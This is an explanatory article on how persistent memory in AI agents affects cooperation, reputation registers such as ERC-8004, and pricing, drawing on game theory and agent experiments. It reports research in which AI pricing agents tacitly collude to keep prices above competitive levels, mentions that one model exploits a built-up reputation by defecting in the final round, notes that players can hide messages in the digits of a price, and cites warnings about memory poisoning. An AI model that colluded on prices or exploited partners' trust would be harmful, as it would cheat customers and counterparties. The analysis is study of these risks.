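# Persistent memory in AI agents and its effects on cooperation, reputation and collusion

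## What agent memory is and how repeated dealings are analysed

An AI agent is a software system in which a machine-learning model chooses actions, such as sending a message, buying a service or setting a price, without a person approving each step. Persistent memory is any record of past dealings that the agent can consult in a later interaction, such as a transcript, the agent's own notes, a searchable store or a register that many agents share. The agent can use this record to respond to a partner's past behaviour by returning a favour, retaliating or declining to deal.

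Game theorists analysed repeated dealings between people and firms decades before anyone built AI agents with persistent memory. They showed that parties who care only about their own gain can keep cooperating if they remember one another and expect to meet again. By the same logic, competing sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI agents behave as the theory predicts.

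### How an agent keeps a record

Most current agents run on a large language model, which by itself retains nothing. Each call to the model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the calls as "independent computations with no persistent memory between them". Continuity comes from the surrounding software, which saves some text after one call and includes some of it in the next prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the managing step, good memory software summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes, so an agent's later behaviour towards a partner depends on what remains after this editing.

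Developers mostly add memory to help agents complete more tasks, and any effect on how agents treat each other is a by-product. Du cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long prompt completed about 45%.

The simplest form of memory is the history itself, pasted into the prompt. Fish and colleagues showed each of their pricing agents every seller's prices for the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profits. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play repeated games and varied the recall length, which is the number of past rounds shown, from 0 to 80. The record of the rounds shown is exact, and only the agent and whoever runs its software can read it. Older rounds are dropped or condensed by the software. Du warns that repeated condensing loses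 rare details first, and that models use material in the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material at either end. In a long relationship, the rare detail may be a partner's single betrayal. If the transcript is saved, a different model can continue from the same prompt, but otherwise the history is lost when the program stops.

An agent can also write notes to itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a directory of files they can create, edit and delete, kept in storage that the developer controls. When the tool is on, the model automatically receives an instruction to read the directory first and to assume that its context, the text it is working from, might vanish at any moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session starts with a fresh context, into which the software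 loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of earlier notes. The agent decides what to write down, and the user can open, change or delete any of it. The notes stay on one machine, and helper agents launched by the main agent do not ordinarily receive them.

A reset therefore erases such an agent's conversation but not its notes. The notes can also survive a change of model, because every Claude model since version 4 can use the memory tool and a developer who upgrades can give the new model its predecessor's files. The new model then inherits its predecessor's interpretation of events. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each agent wrote down "plans and insights" every period and read them back in the next, so it could keep a conclusion about a rival after it could no longer see the 100 periods of prices that had prompted it.

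Notes become unwieldy once there are thousands of them, and the usual solution is a searchable store. In Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, a language model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with those already stored. The agent later retrieves either all the entries or only those most similar to the matter at hand. Each collection belongs to one identity, typically a user. The operator sets who may read or write it and can give entries an expiry date. The store survives any reset of the agent, including any false entries in it. Google Cloud warns of "memory poisoning", in which an agent keeps acting on false information in future sessions. Several agents can also share one store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that some agents may only read and others may also write, with a log of which agent and session each memory came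 from. A firm could use such a store to let all its purchasing agents see how a supplier had treated any of them.

Each of these stores belongs to a single operator, whereas a shared register is open to agents with different owners, including agents that have never met. The main working example is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, traced its use from its launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May. One register gives each agent an identity, and another collects scores from its clients, which anybody can read. Owners cannot rate their own agents from their own addresses. A client can withdraw a score, but this only flags it as withdrawn, because nothing is deleted from the ledger. The identity is a token that its owner can sell. The agent's reputation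 is tied to that token, so it stays the same when the owner replaces the model behind the agent and passes to the buyer when the owner sells the token. An owner with a bad record can also register again under a new identity.

By mid-May the three blockchains in the study held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. But Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with at least one service address. More than 98% of the feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, cites this last finding as a reason not to let an agent spend money based on a score.

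### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists start with a single encounter, the stage game, and study what changes when the same players repeat it. The standard stage game for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

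| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one point more by defecting. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

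In a repeated game, a strategy is a plan for every history that might arise, and it can include threats. Nash equilibrium is too permissive here because it allows threats that players would not want to carry out. Suppose two sellers each threaten to price below cost for ever if the other undercuts. If both believe the threat, neither undercuts and the threat is never carried out, so the plans can form a Nash equilibrium. But selling at a loss for ever would be worse for either seller than almost anything else they could do. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point onward, including points the players never expect to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, a threat to defect for ever after a defection meets this requirement, because defecting is the best reply to a player who defects. Cooperating until someone defects, and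 then defecting for ever, is known as grim trigger.

The threat of future punishment deters players more when they place more weight on the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one, and runs from 0 to just under 1. A payoff two rounds away counts δ² as much as one today, so a payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5, endless cooperation is worth 4 and endless defection 2. At δ = 0.9, they are worth 20 and 10. The immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator is 1 point in either case, so defection becomes less attractive as δ rises. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, builds on this to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

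δ can also be read as the chance that another round follows. Liu and colleagues told their agents that this chance was high, typically 99%, which implies about 100 rounds on average. Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

### Two sellers and the price they charge

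Price competition has the same structure, with a high price in the role of cooperation. The model in most of the algorithmic pricing literature comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make, and set their prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. Firm 1 then sells

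q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that cuts its price draws customers from its rival and from that last group.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive or Bertrand–Nash price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. It is above cost because the products differ, so a firm that raises its price slightly does not lose every customer. The monopoly price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The formula gives each firm a profit of about 0.34 per period when both charge the monopoly price and about 0.22 when both charge the competitive price. If one charges 1.47 while the other stays at 1.92, the cheaper firm earns about 0.37 and the other about 0.12. These four profits have the same ranking as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma.

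Any price above the one-period equilibrium is supracompetitive. To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. In the example, an average profit of 0.28 gives a Δ of about one half. Δ measures profit, so it falls again if sellers overshoot the monopoly price. Small values also need care. The algorithms in that study could choose only from 15 evenly spaced prices, and merely rounding the competitive price up to the next one available would produce a Δ of about 12%.

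Sellers can keep prices high through explicit or tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, they communicate and agree on prices. In tacit collusion, they do neither, but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. As Calvano and colleagues note, competition law typically targets only explicit agreements. Algorithms that learn to collude tacitly would therefore be awkward for regulators.

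Researchers also define "collusion" differently, and the definition determines whether collusion requires memory. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. A seller with no record of past prices cannot punish a price cut, so by this definition it cannot collude, however much it charges. Fish and colleagues use the term "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to do so by a human, which means that sellers without memory can collude.

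### Agents that learn values and agents that read text

The sellers in the study by Calvano and colleagues are Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. The situation, or state, is the set of prices that both firms charged in the last k periods, where k is the recall length. With 15 possible prices, two firms and k = 1, there are 225 states and 15 actions in each, so 3,375 cells. After each period the agent updates the cell it has just used:

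new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience displaces old. The agent chooses prices at random at first, then, as it experiments less, more often chooses the price with the highest value in its current row. At mid-range settings, behaviour took 850,000 periods on average to settle. Longer recall slows learning further because even k = 2 requires a table of about 759,000 cells.

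Before a language-model agent is used, its developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of writing, then adjusts it towards responses that people prefer. In the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues, the prompt contained the goal of maximising long-run profit, the product's cost, a rough price ceiling, the market history and the agent's earlier notes. The model wrote out its reasoning, revised the notes and set a price. The model itself did not change during the 300-period run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that keep memories in the model's parameters or internal activations, but the experiments on cooperation and pricing rely mostly on text.

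An experiment that "removes memory" may remove quite different things, depending on the type of agent and which data it loses. If a Q-learning agent loses only last period's prices, it keeps its strategy and has new prices after one period. If it loses its Q-table, it has to learn everything again. A language-model agent that loses its transcript and notes has no information about its particular rival, but it keeps whatever it learned in training about rivals in general, including price wars.

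Researchers hold four competing views of what memory does. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that memory enables cooperation, because an agent whose partners can see its past conduct has a selfish reason to behave well. According to Liu and colleagues, memory erodes cooperation, because many language-model agents given a long history grow defensive and stop looking ahead. Evidence from Calvano and colleagues suggests that memory enables collusion, because sellers that can observe past prices learn to punish whoever cuts prices. Some economists reply that memory matters little to prices, because the way algorithms learn can keep prices high even when the algorithms cannot recall any past period.

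## The case that remembering a partner makes cooperation rational

The argument that memory enables cooperation rests on the folk theorem, whose standard form assumes that players have perfect records. Researchers have since studied how short the record can be and what happens when players make mistakes.

### What the folk theorem covers

*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) explains that the folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, although nobody had published it. The theorem concerns the average payoff each player gets per round when a game repeats without end. A set of average payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by playing the outcomes of the stage game in some proportion. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to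 when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1, because B can hold A down to 1 by always defecting, and A can secure that much by always defecting too.

The theorem states that for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minmax, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough (δ close enough to 1). Permanent cooperation, at 2 points each, qualifies, but so do many less attractive arrangements. Memory can therefore support a lopsided relationship as well as a fair one. Suppose that in every five rounds both players cooperate three times, and in the other two A cooperates while B defects. A then averages 1.2 points and B 2.4. If B will defect forever once A refuses, a patient A does better to comply, because 1.2 is more than the 1 it would average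 after refusing.

The original theorem dealt only with Nash equilibria, which may rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In 1971 James Friedman proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium, covering payoffs that are better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The punishment is to play that equilibrium for ever, and no player gains by abandoning it alone. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1986 to feasible payoffs above the minmax. This was harder because holding someone to the minmax can also hurt the punishers. In their construction the punishment ends after a limited time. With three or more players, the punishers then get a bonus, which is possible only if the game allows the players' payoffs to vary independently. Friedman's proof is enough for the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is both the stage game's equilibrium and the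 harshest punishment available.

### How patient the players have to be

Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, because from then on both defect. The later rounds are worth δ + δ² + …, or δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

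Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so

δ ≥ 1/2.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player then faces the same comparison. If δ is the chance of another round, then at the threshold the relationship lasts two rounds on average. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from one defection (here 3 − 2) divided by the difference between the payoffs from a successful defection and mutual defection (here 3 − 1).

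B's memory gives A a reason to cooperate, and A's own memory matters because it lets A punish B. The calculation also assumes that every defection stays on record, but memory software that condenses old rounds may lose one. Suppose both players rely on a shared log that keeps each defection with probability m, and they carry on cooperating if the log loses it. Defecting then brings 3 points now, followed by endless defection with probability m and endless cooperation otherwise. The same algebra gives a threshold of δ ≥ 1/(1 + m). If the log keeps half of all defections, δ must be at least 2/3, and if it keeps none, no δ below 1 is high enough.

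### How much the players have to remember

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. The best reply to any such strategy is to defect every time.

A single remembered round is enough to change this. Suppose each player cooperates in the first round, and afterwards only if both cooperated in the round before. Once either player defects, both defect in the next round, and since they then remember that round, they keep defecting in every round after it. The punishment continues even when the players no longer remember who defected first. A player who tries to end it by cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1, and the other player still defects in the next round. This short-memory version of grim trigger is subgame-perfect under the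 same condition as the original, δ ≥ 1/2.

More complicated arrangements may need more memory. In *Repeated games with one-memory* (2009), Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved that remembering one round is enough for the folk theorem if the players have a rich enough range of actions, with an extra condition on punishments when there are only two players. The players can then encode the whole history in tiny variations of their latest move, as a seller could hide a message in the last digits of a price. Players with only two actions can't do this, but the same economists showed in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (2016) that a finite number of remembered rounds is still enough in games with few actions. Patient players can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax, and the number of rounds they need to remember depends only on how close they want to get.

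A longer window alone does not solve the problem. A 2011 draft of that paper gives an example in which A and B take turns defecting on each other. With the payoffs used here, each would average 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, both are supposed to defect for ever. Now suppose the players recall only the last M rounds, and the breach is the oldest round they can see. The player whose turn it would have been to cooperate can do so anyway, giving up one point. The breach then drops out of view, the last M rounds look like perfect turn-taking, and the alternation resumes. The threat of permanent punishment is therefore empty, however large M is. An AI agent given only a sliding window of recent rounds could have the same problem. Barlo and colleagues avoid it with "signal sequences", runs of moves that the players perform every so often so that they can always tell from recent play whether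 a punishment is under way.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson made a different argument for short memory, showing that a player gains nothing from remembering more than one round if its opponent remembers only one. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, explain that there is no advantage in taking into account history that the opponent ignores. Against such an opponent, for any long-memory strategy there is a short-memory one that gives both players the same payoffs. But this takes the opponent's strategy as given. A player that does not yet know what sort of partner it has can learn more from fifty rounds than from one, and an agent dealing with somebody else's agent will often be in that position.

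Unequal memory can also hurt the player who has less of it. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, Mailath and Olszewski describe earlier results in which players with long recall coordinate in ways that an opponent with shorter recall cannot detect, and so can push its payoff below the minmax it could secure if they acted independently. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019) shows that the amount of such coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall to the opponent's.

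### Mistakes and forgiveness

An agent may defect by accident, for instance because it misreads its notes. Under grim trigger, one accident ends cooperation for good. If each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat, which seems gentler, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose A and B both use it and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, averaging 1.5 each, until another mistake restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In a very long game, two tit-for-tat players average about 1.5 rather than 2 even if mistakes are extremely rare, because when mistakes are rarer, the bad patterns also last longer.

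Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by answering a defection with cooperation with probability q. If q is too high, a partner can gain by always defecting. That partner gets 3 points with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2q, which is more than the 2 points from cooperating if q is above 1/2. Glynatsi and colleagues express this limit as 1 − c/b, where c is the points a player gives up by cooperating (1 here) and b is the points the partner gains (2 here).

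That figure holds for very patient players. For less patient players, a defector gains 1 point now and loses an expected 2(1 − q) points in the next round, so the limit becomes q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ). A player can forgive at most about 44% of defections at δ = 0.9, and none at δ = 0.5.

Longer memory lets players punish each defection more lightly. Glynatsi and colleagues found that when players count how often a partner defected in the last n rounds, each defection must lower the chance of cooperation by at least c/(nb), or 1/(2n) with these payoffs. After one defection, a player who remembers two rounds can still cooperate 75% of the time, and a player who remembers ten can do so 95% of the time. The total penalty is the same because each defection counts against the partner for n rounds. These strategies remain equilibria even if the partner has a longer memory.

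Players who remember more rounds can also make a punishment long enough to deter defection without making it permanent. Suppose each player cooperates only if the two made the same move in the previous round. After a mistake, both defect once and then cooperate again. A deliberate defector gains 1 point and loses only δ in the round of mutual defection, so the punishment is too weak to deter. If the players require matching moves in both of the last two rounds, the defector loses δ + δ², which outweighs the gain once δ is above about 0.62. With three rounds of recall the threshold falls to about 0.54, close to grim trigger's 0.5, but a mistake leads to three rounds of mutual defection instead of ending cooperation permanently. Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied this family of strategies in 2017.

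Glynatsi and colleagues tested whether players would arrive at such strategies by simulating populations of 100 players who started out always defecting, tried random strategies and imitated those that scored well. Populations whose players remembered more rounds, up to three, became more cooperative. The benefit was much smaller when players could use only the number of defections and not their order, so some of the value of a longer record comes from knowing when each defection happened.

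### What the theorem leaves open

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. If B will defect whatever A does, A does best by defecting too. The folk theorem therefore shows that memory makes cooperation possible among selfish players, but not that they will cooperate.

Still, a patient player need not be very confident in its partner to try cooperating. Suppose A thinks that B is using grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect, and A is choosing between the same two strategies. Grim trigger is better for A if p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The minimum probability is about 67% at δ = 0.6, 11% at δ = 0.9, and 1% at δ = 0.99. A player that tries to cooperate with a defector loses one point once, while successful cooperation in a long relationship is worth far more. This is perhaps the best reason to expect patient players with good records to end up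 cooperating.

People behave roughly this way. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which 70% to 90% of human strategies resembled permanent defection when the game was likely to end soon and the temptation to defect was large. When the game was likely to last longer and the temptation was smaller, people were more forgiving and more of them played something like tit-for-tat.

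### Language-model agents with the same partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten rounds with each other and with simple scripted partners. The prompts contained the full history and the number of rounds, so purely selfish players who reasoned back from the last round would never cooperate. GPT-4 cooperated with another copy of itself in all ten rounds. Claude 2 defected in 80% to 90% of rounds whoever its partner was, and Llama 2 never defected, even against a partner that always did.

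GPT-4 was also very unforgiving. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in all nine. This looks like grim trigger, but it was also the higher-scoring choice. Defecting on a cooperator earned 10 points in this version of the game and mutual cooperation earned 8, so GPT-4 got 90 points from those nine rounds instead of 72. The scripted partner never retaliated, and without retaliation the folk theorem gives no reason to cooperate. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, which is when forgiveness makes sense. People respond similarly to the same hint.

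Fontana and colleagues ran much longer games of 100 rounds each, with 100 games per condition. Their opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case it almost always did too. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but switched fairly abruptly to cooperation as the opponent's rate passed 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time even with opponents that mostly defected. The researchers describe the models as at least as cooperative as typical human players, which is fair as a description of their dispositions. But the random opponents did not react to the models' moves, so always defecting was the most profitable strategy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models cooperate because they expect a partner to remember.

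Fontana and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the models had in their prompts. Against a permanent defector, Llama 2 began defecting within 5 to 10 rounds. It kept defecting when its prompt included only the last 10 rounds, but with the full history it drifted back to cooperation and cooperated all the time after round 50. Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect, a decline in cooperation with longer histories, but Llama 2's return to cooperation was no more sensible. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had a bias towards cooperation and struggled to use long prompts. Recall length made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

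In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI and Google models played 20 rounds against a partner that always defected. At round 14, the software deleted the partner's defections from the histories in some games. Cooperation in those games fell from 26.9% before the deletion to 21.9% after it. In games with untouched histories, it fell slightly more, from 25.2% to 19.8%. The researchers conclude that the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued even after the evidence for it was gone. But a model with no memory outside its prompt could probably keep such a pattern only through the remaining text, such as its own past defections. The earlier averages also include the opening rounds, when the agents had little reason to retaliate. The safest reading is that deleting the defections had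 little effect on cooperation.

Other experiments with repeated play have had mixed results. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), agents built on Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went by. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran tournaments that each had six agents using the same small open model. Two of the three models they tested cooperated more when repeated meetings were combined with rivalry between teams than with either alone. The instructions may have contributed to this. In the tournaments without teams, each agent's goal was "to have the highest personal score". An agent with that goal benefits from the others' losses, whereas the folk theorem assumes players who care only about their own points.

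The largest recent test is by Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covered 25 models, and most of its games, including the prisoner's dilemma, lasted ten rounds, with the full history and the number of rounds in the prompt. Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three models illustrate the range:

| | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
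|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The overall rates are not quite comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro faced only scripted partners while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. The models' reactions to a partner's last move are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both used the record much as direct reciprocity requires, while GPT-5 Nano barely responded to the same kind of record in its prompt.

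The two reciprocators behaved differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer punish it. This is good evidence that its cooperation depended on the future. It still cooperated more than strict backward induction allows, and Affonso compares it to a player who builds a reputation and then exploits it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in most final rounds, where people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. The threat of retaliation cannot explain this. Affonso suggests that training may have made the model value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may just not reason backwards from the end.

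Cooperation rates also changed greatly between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An agent can keep its notes through such an upgrade and still treat an old partner differently, and the partner could not predict the change from its own records.

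## The case that shared records let strangers cooperate

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the two sides will meet again. An agent that buys data from thousands of sellers may deal with most of them only once. But if each seller can look up how the agent treated the others, the agent still has something to lose by cheating. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity. A helps B because B has helped others, and by doing so A earns help from C.

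### How often strangers must know the record

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the standard model in 1998. Players meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Each player has a public image score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Donors who use image scoring help only recipients whose score is high enough. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, such strategies could spread through a population even though the same two players rarely met twice.

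The condition for this to work is easiest to see with only two labels, good and bad. Suppose a donor knows the recipient's label with probability q, and helps unless it knows that the label is bad. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who always helps pays c and receives b. A player who always refuses pays nothing but soon has a bad label. It then receives b only from donors who do not know this, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping is better if

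b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so strangers could sustain cooperation only if they knew each other's records more than half the time. If the partner gained 5 points instead, knowing them one time in five would be enough.

The required q is higher when players discount future benefits. If a player's turn to receive comes one round after its turn to give, the benefit counts only δ times as much, and the condition becomes δq > c/b. With δ = 0.9 and c/b = 1/2, q has to exceed about 56%. The record must also be credible, and q is probably far below one half on Ethereum's registers, where almost none of the feedback came with evidence of a real transaction.

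### Telling a justified refusal from a selfish one

Image scoring penalizes players for refusing to help cheats, even though the system depends on such refusals. Suppose B has a bad score because it cheats, and A refuses to help B. A's score falls just as if A had turned away an honest player. C sees the lower score and refuses to help A, and then C's score falls too. A selfish player who foresees this will help B to protect its own score. If everyone does that, nobody punishes cheats and players gain by cheating.

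Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986, which he called standing. A player who refuses someone in bad standing keeps its own good standing. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work. A rule has to give the donor a new label in eight situations, because the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. That makes 256 possible rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined each one with 16 possible policies on whom to help, and looked for combinations in which players nearly always help and nobody gains by switching to another policy. Eight combinations stood out, now known as the "leading eight". They assign these new labels to the donor:

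| Donor's old label | Recipient's label | New label if donor helps | New label if donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

The eight rules differ only in the three cells marked "varies". All eight let a good player refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation, and let a bad player regain a good reputation by helping a good player.

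Applying such a rule takes more information, because an observer judging A's refusal needs to know B's label at the time, which depends on how B had treated earlier partners and on those partners' labels. Researchers call this higher-order information. The observers also have to agree on the labels. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that the leading eight do much worse when each player keeps a private list of labels that sometimes contains mistakes. If A wrongly believes that B is bad and refuses to help, everyone who believes B is good will mark A as bad, and the disagreement spreads. Agents that each summarise events in their own notes could easily develop the same kind of disagreement. A register that published labels would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide the labels.

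People may need less information to judge each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues as evidence that people mostly judge others by what they did, without considering whom they did it to.

### Communities with simple records or none

In theory, strangers can cooperate without a shared record. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori analysed a community in which each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the player who started it, so a patient enough player will not defect first.

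The punishment is slow, however. If everyone in a community of 1,000 meets one partner per round, the number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least ten rounds to reach everybody, and the first defector exploits cooperators in the meantime. Players also need a reason to start defecting after they meet a defector, since they could slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate. Kandori assumed that a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector to make defecting worthwhile. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that this assumption was unnecessary. He also showed that players who can all see the same random signal, such as a lottery number, can use it to call off a punishment, so that one mistake does not end cooperation for good. Even so, innocent players suffer for the acts of others. In an open network of AI agents, where some agents will always be faulty or hostile,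 defection would rarely stop spreading for long.

In two papers published in 2020 and 2021, Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky studied how much cooperation a very simple record can support. In the simplest version, the record is the number of times a player has defected. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than some fixed number of defections, and otherwise both defect. The allowance matters because the count includes defections made by mistake and defections against partners who had reached the limit.

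Suppose one more defection on a player's record lowers their future payoff by H points. H must be more than the player gains by defecting on a cooperator, or good players will cheat each other. It must also be less than the player gains by defecting on a defector, or good players will not punish bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, both gains are exactly 1 point, so no value of H works. If a lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, the gain from defecting on a defector would rise to 2, and an H of 1.5 would work. Clark and colleagues proved that records of a player's own actions can robustly support cooperation only in games like this modified one, where a player gains more by defecting on a defector than on a cooperator.

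They also found that the restriction disappears if the record includes both players' moves in each meeting. Players can then tell a defection against a defector from a defection against a cooperator without tracing a chain of earlier partners. This finding is useful for designing registers for AI agents. Ethereum's register collects clients' scores of agents but not the clients' own conduct, so a reader cannot tell whether an agent served a client badly because the client had not paid.

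### Fresh names and fading reputations

A player may be able to escape a bad reputation by changing its name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, with online markets in mind. If players can change names freely and newcomers are treated well, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again. Communities can protect themselves by treating newcomers badly at first, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate in its first round while its established partner defects, so the newcomer gets 0 points instead of 2. A player who defects and then changes its name gains 1 point but loses 2δ points in the next round, so it loses overall if δ is above 1/2.

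Honest newcomers face the same initial distrust, and Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better. An entry fee would make it safe to trust newcomers, but would shut out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also proposed giving each person a single free name that cannot be replaced. This is harder for AI agents because one owner can run thousands of copies, so a name would have to be tied to the owner to have the same effect. Ethereum's registers lack this protection because they let owners register again. The experiments with language-model agents described below gave every agent a fixed name, so they do not test what happens when agents can change names.

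Reputations can also fade when sellers keep the same name. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved this in 2004 for markets where buyers see results but not effort, and where honest work sometimes fails. Some sellers might be honest by nature, while others are honest only when it is profitable. Suppose an honest seller's work fails 10% of the time and a cheat's fails 40% of the time. If buyers think a seller is 50% likely to be honest, one failure lowers that to 20%. If they are already 99% sure, one failure lowers it only to about 96%. A seller with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat now and then without damaging it much. But the extra failures add up, and buyers who can see the whole record eventually work out what kind of seller they are dealing with, so the reputation stops influencing anyone.

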